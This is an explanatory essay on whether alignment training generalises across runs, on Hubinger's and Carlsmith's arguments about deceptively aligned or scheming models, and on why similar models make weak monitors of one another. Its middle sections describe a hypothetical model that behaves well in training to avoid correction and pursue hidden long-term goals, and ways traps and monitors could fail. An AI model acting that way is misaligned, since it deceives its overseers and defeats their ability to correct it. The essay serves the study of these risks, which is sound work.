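A little good data might have broad effects if a little harmful data can. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories and articles about AI systems that behave well or badly, and found that the models' own choices shifted in the same direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests this approach on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

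The researchers trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on the same number about misbehaving ones. They omitted this stage for a third version. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

The versions ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, and differed less on questions from an AI safety textbook. In ordinary chat, the version trained on documents about good behaviour did no better overall than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the versions did not differ consistently.

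The model trained on documents about misbehaviour behaved better than the other on one chat benchmark. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model and help it learn good behaviour later. But each version had only one run, and Itzhak and colleagues' results show that some tendencies can change sign between seeds, so chance alone may explain some of the odd reversals. Repeating the runs would show how much of the difference comes from the documents.

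In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding good conduct directly had wider effects. They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, across 12 subject areas. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. The team trained a baseline model with the same compute on standard data only.

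The new model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests from outside the project, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while three showed a significant decline. To check whether the model had improved only because its training covered the test topics, the team trained another model using only health conversations for the 5%. That model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

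Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Afterwards, the model with the extra training still scored higher on alignment than the baseline, and its score had fallen less. They say further work is needed to find out why.

The contrast with midtraining suggests that rewarding conduct in realistic conversations generalises better than training on text about how AI systems behave. This is tentative because the experiments also differ in their models, data and stage of training. The 53 tests are also not 53 independent confirmations. The significance tests show how confidently one can say that two particular models differ, but not how much the difference would vary with new seeds.

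It is also unclear whether "aligned" is one disposition. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was above chance but only 0.11, so a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another. Two runs could agree on honesty and still differ on reward hacking, so an experimenter who repeats this training should compare the runs test by test as well as on average. Repeating it from a second pretrained model would then show how much of the runs' agreement came from the reward.

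## Judging one deployed model from many training runs

A developer who has spent months training one large model can't train it a hundred more times, but can afford to train smaller models with the same recipe and to repeat the final stage of training several times. These runs are evidence about the recipe, and the deployed model is one product of that recipe at a larger size. Size can change the result. In Zhao and colleagues' question-formation experiment, the larger networks disagreed more clearly. A result that holds at several sizes is therefore a better guide to the deployed model than a result from one size.

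Where possible, testing the deployed model on an input is better than inferring its answer from smaller related models. A direct test can't show whether a good result came from the data or from a lucky seed, or which untested inputs deserve attention, but the other runs can help with both.

### Four cases

| Other runs | What to conclude | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree and are right | The recipe probably produces the intended behaviour on inputs like these | Confirm it on the deployed model, then try new kinds of separating test and new pretraining seeds |
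| Agree and are wrong | The data or a shared bias favours another rule, which the deployed model probably follows too | Restrict that use, and add training examples that only the intended rule fits |
| Disagree on tested cases | The training leaves these cases open, so the deployed model's behaviour is partly luck | Test the deployed model, and add deciding examples before the next training |
| Disagree on cases nobody tested | Nobody knows what the deployed model does there | Find these cases by comparing the runs' outputs, and ask people to judge them |

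Even when every run generalises correctly, the number of runs limits what we can conclude. Twenty successes out of twenty are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. If all twenty runs started from the same pretrained model, they provide almost no evidence about models pretrained from other seeds.

When every run makes the same error, as the BERT runs did with passive sentences, bad luck can't be the explanation, so retraining with another seed or taking a vote among the runs probably won't help. The developer can try a correction on the small runs first and pay for another large run only if the correction works.

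When runs score differently on a test, it may be reasonable to deploy the one with the best score, but that score is weak evidence about anything the test doesn't measure, as it was for the ImageNet networks. The next version of the model, trained on the same feedback, could also turn out differently.

The developer can find disagreements that existing tests don't cover without knowing the correct answers. They can give 10,000 real requests to every run and, if the answers differ in substance on 3% of them, ask people to review those 300. Some differences will only reflect the smaller models' lower ability. The method also misses errors that all the runs share and problems on requests unlike any in the sample.

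### How much one run reveals about another

How much weight these other runs deserve depends on path dependence, which is how much small differences during training affect the final model. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes two extremes. If path dependence is high, runs can end in very different models, and predicting the outcome requires following training step by step. If it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, so one can predict the outcome by asking which solution the training method favours overall.

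Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is the hundred BERT runs and reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed in one run and fail in another. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, because networks trained on arithmetic eventually converged on the exact algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of reaching a particular solution was fairly similar under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, and under drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. This suggests that the path training takes matters little. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence.

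The evidence from grokking is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that the order in which a network builds its abilities could still influence the algorithm it ends with. If every run has to learn one thing before another, the runs may all agree because they learned things in the same order. Some of Qin and colleagues' runs also never settled on a rule, so late convergence isn't universal.

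Path dependence is also easier to demonstrate than to rule out. A single input on which two runs reliably differ shows that there is some, but showing that there is none would require the runs to match on practically every input. The degree of path dependence probably also varies with the kind of training. Reinforcement learning should be more sensitive to chance differences early in training than learning from fixed text is, because the model's own actions determine what it learns from next.

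High path dependence would make other training runs less informative about the deployed model, but it might make that model's early snapshots more informative, because traits that appeared early would tend to persist. Low path dependence would make other runs more informative and early snapshots less so, since a late change could erase what an early check had found. Both kinds of evidence can also be weak in the same training process. The PolyPythias runs differed from one another, and their early snapshots predicted their final scores poorly.

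### A model that behaves well to avoid correction

Hubinger uses the two extremes to ask whether training would produce a model that behaves well only for strategic reasons. He assumes that training is so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the trainers want. At least three kinds of model would then behave identically in training. In a game where the trainers want the model to collect coins, they would be:

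| Kind of model | What it pursues | Why it collects coins in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internally aligned | Coins | Coins are its goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever the trainers want | It has worked out that they want coins |
| Deceptively aligned | Something else, over the long term | It expects training to change it if it does anything else |

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Hubinger's scenario for high path dependence leads to such a model in five steps:

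1. The model learns proxies, which are goals that roughly match the intended one, such as "go right".
2. Its proxies and its knowledge of the world improve together, so it comes to understand the training process before its proxies are perfect.
3. It now knows more about what the trainers want than its proxies express, and it would earn more reward by acting on that knowledge.
4. The easiest way for training to achieve this is to turn the proxies into long-term goals. The model then works out for itself that it should play along for now.
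5. From then on its goals no longer affect its reward, so training has no reason to correct them.

The CoinRun results support the first step, although moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the problem. Proxies may therefore be easier to correct than the argument assumes. The second step is plausible for language models because their pretraining data includes a lot about machine learning. Knowing how training works is different from recognising that one is being trained, but Carlsmith thinks a capable pretrained model may already be close to recognising this.

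The third step doesn't by itself favour deception, because the model could also use its knowledge by adopting the goal "do what the trainers want". Hubinger thinks this route is longer than the route to deception. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works only if that thing is its mother. Training would have to correct every mistake about whose wishes count and how to identify them, whereas a deceptive model would correct its own behaviour as soon as it noticed the mistake.

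The fourth step is the most doubtful. *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of Carlsmith's report, examines it in detail. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes small changes that each improve the reward. A model that cares only about coins in the current level might earn nothing extra by caring slightly about the next level, so SGD would have no gradual improvement to follow. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but can't rule out that some gradual route exists in a network with so many weights.

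Even then, a harmless goal may be closer to the model's current one. Training has already been pushing the model towards the rewarded goal, so changing "round gold things in this level" to "gold coins in this level" could be easier than making the goal long-term. But a great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, and only one has to be close. Carlsmith compares this to living within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest is probably Chinese. The comparison fails if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood. Scheming goals may be clustered like this, because reaching any of them from a short-term goal requires extending the goal's time horizon. If the model has no separate goal, only habits suited to the current task, turning it into a schemer would probably take even more work.

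Carlsmith also notes that Hubinger's list leaves out a model that pursues reward within the current task. Such a model would do at least as well in training as a schemer. Højmark and colleagues studied copies of o3 that increasingly followed what they believed the grader rewarded. These copies resemble the reward-pursuing model more than any of the three on Hubinger's list.

As for the fifth step, training keeps changing the weights after the model starts to play along, which may change its goals. A model that expected this would have less reason to play along, since that wouldn't preserve its goals.

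### The same question without a path

In Hubinger's scenario for low path dependence, the order of training doesn't matter, so he compares the finished models. Suppose training favours simple solutions, and the probability of a solution halves with every additional bit needed to describe it. If $K_a$ and $K_d$ are the description lengths of an aligned and a deceptive model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})} = 2^{K_a - K_d}.$$

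All the models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of what the trainers want, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and work out the rest by reasoning. A difference of 10 bits would make the deceptive model 1,024 times as likely. Hubinger thinks trainers might be able to overcome a difference of that size, but that 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training. He doesn't know how large the difference is.

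Carlsmith expects a schemer's simpler goal to save little, because the schemer still needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values to imitate an aligned model. It saves only what it would take to make those concepts its goal. It also has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is safe to stop pretending, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

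Hubinger accepts that the extra reasoning is a disadvantage but doubts that it will matter much. He points to experiments in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data, and infers that selecting for little computation makes models generalise badly. But a network with fewer weights also takes less space to describe, so the result could count against selecting for simplicity as much as against selecting for speed.

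Carlsmith estimates the overall risk at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has been trained on long real-world tasks with standard methods. He thinks shorter tasks, or more thorough training before the model understands its situation, could lower the risk.

In both scenarios, ordinary tests would put every run in the "agree and are right" row of the guide. More seeds would help only if the tests included a situation in which the model appeared able to misbehave unnoticed. Hubinger expects such traps to expose some early deceptive models, but warns that training a model on the traps it fell for might only make it more cautious. A developer could instead keep the traps out of training and use them to count how many runs fail.

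### What counting possible goals can show

The intuition behind much of this is a counting argument. Many different goals would motivate scheming, but only a few specific goals lead to good performance without it, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks can't generalise.

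They use an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

functions fit the examples, a number with about 430 million digits. Almost all of them give wrong answers to new sums, yet the network generalised. Networks are also capable of failing. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. The number of bad solutions therefore says little about which one training will find unless we know the learner's bias. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

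One answer is that they should have counted programs instead of functions. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are closely linked, because more programs implement a simpler rule. If a program has 2,000 bits of space, a rule that needs 100 bits leaves 1,900 free, so $2^{1900}$ programs implement it, while a rule that needs 1,000 bits has only $2^{1000}$. Counting programs therefore favours short general rules over long lists of memorised answers, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise. It may also favour simple long-term goals over complicated human ones.

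This version survives the comparison with addition, but it now depends mostly on the assumption about what is simple. Nobody has shown that a long-term goal is simple for a real network in the required sense. The success of ordinary generalisation doesn't refute this version either, because a schemer also generalises well, in that it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, in which we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and then choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we specify how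 to choose, and the same applies to choosing a goal at random.

A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing. The post's author replied that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, but evolution produces legs quite easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train models.

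That seems right, so neither 25% nor 0.1% is a measured frequency. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs produce schemers, researchers would need a test that can recognise a schemer and 2,995 runs in which it finds none.

### Would training favour human concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to hope for a favourable bias. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to the rest of the world and drops everything else. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about its effect on its surroundings. According to the hypothesis, the world contains many such summaries, a wide range of learners will learn the same ones, and ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are among them. If "honesty" is also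 one of them, a few examples might be enough to pick it out in every run.

The best support in the experiments described earlier is the growing similarity between language models and vision models, part of which remained after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. But the similarity was low, and pictures with captions test concepts like "dog" better than "honesty".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents may be a counterexample, since many tracked an image's red or green channel instead of yellow as people see it. But they were small networks trained only on mazes, and the hypothesis is more plausible for models with broad training.

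A model can also represent a concept without acting on it, like the networks that encoded the right auxiliary but moved the wrong one. Hubinger's deceptive model likewise represents exactly what the trainers want. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives stronger support for the claim that models represent the same concepts than for the claim that they behave alike.

### Agreement makes models worse checks on one another

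Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. This works best when the two make different mistakes. The BERT runs shared most of their errors, so one run would have been poor at checking another.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the problem across models from different developers. Their measure of similarity has the same form as the chance-corrected agreement used earlier, $(A-C)/(1-C)$, but uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. For multiple-choice questions, $A$ is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. For questions with $k$ options,

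$$C = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If both averages are 80% and there are four options, $C$ is 65%. Two models that agree 75% of the time then have a similarity of 0.28. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, they still found a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model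 judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama 51%. Preventing models from judging themselves is therefore not enough to make the marks fair.

Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

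They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The questions could explain part of this trend, since capable models mostly fail on the hardest ones and on any with a wrong answer key, where all good models will be marked wrong together. The judges all date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model from another company is an independent check. It is safer to collect known errors of the deployed model and measure how many the proposed monitor catches.

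Agreement between runs helps the developer by making the recipe predictable, but a monitor is useful only if it doesn't share the deployed model's errors. The developer could build the monitor from a different pretrained model and different data, and accept that it will raise some false alarms.

### Questions the UK government's agenda leaves open

UK AISI lists several of these problems as unresolved in its agenda. It asks which measurable quantities distinguish the different solutions that runs reach, and which training conditions, such as the learning rate or the order of the data, reliably lead to a particular solution. It also asks whether monitoring those quantities would take few enough resources for developers to use it to intervene during a large run. A related question is whether there are critical periods in which a model learns most of its goals, which would determine when an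 early check is worth making.

The agenda asks how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies and which choices of architecture and optimiser make these tendencies more or less likely. It also says that researchers still need to establish when AI-assisted human supervision of AI works, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them.

UK AISI knows of no earlier work on whether a measurable statistic could reveal that a model is concealing a goal different from the one it was trained on. The agenda also covers the model size at which such a statistic, if one exists, would rise sharply, and whether results from smaller models could predict that size.
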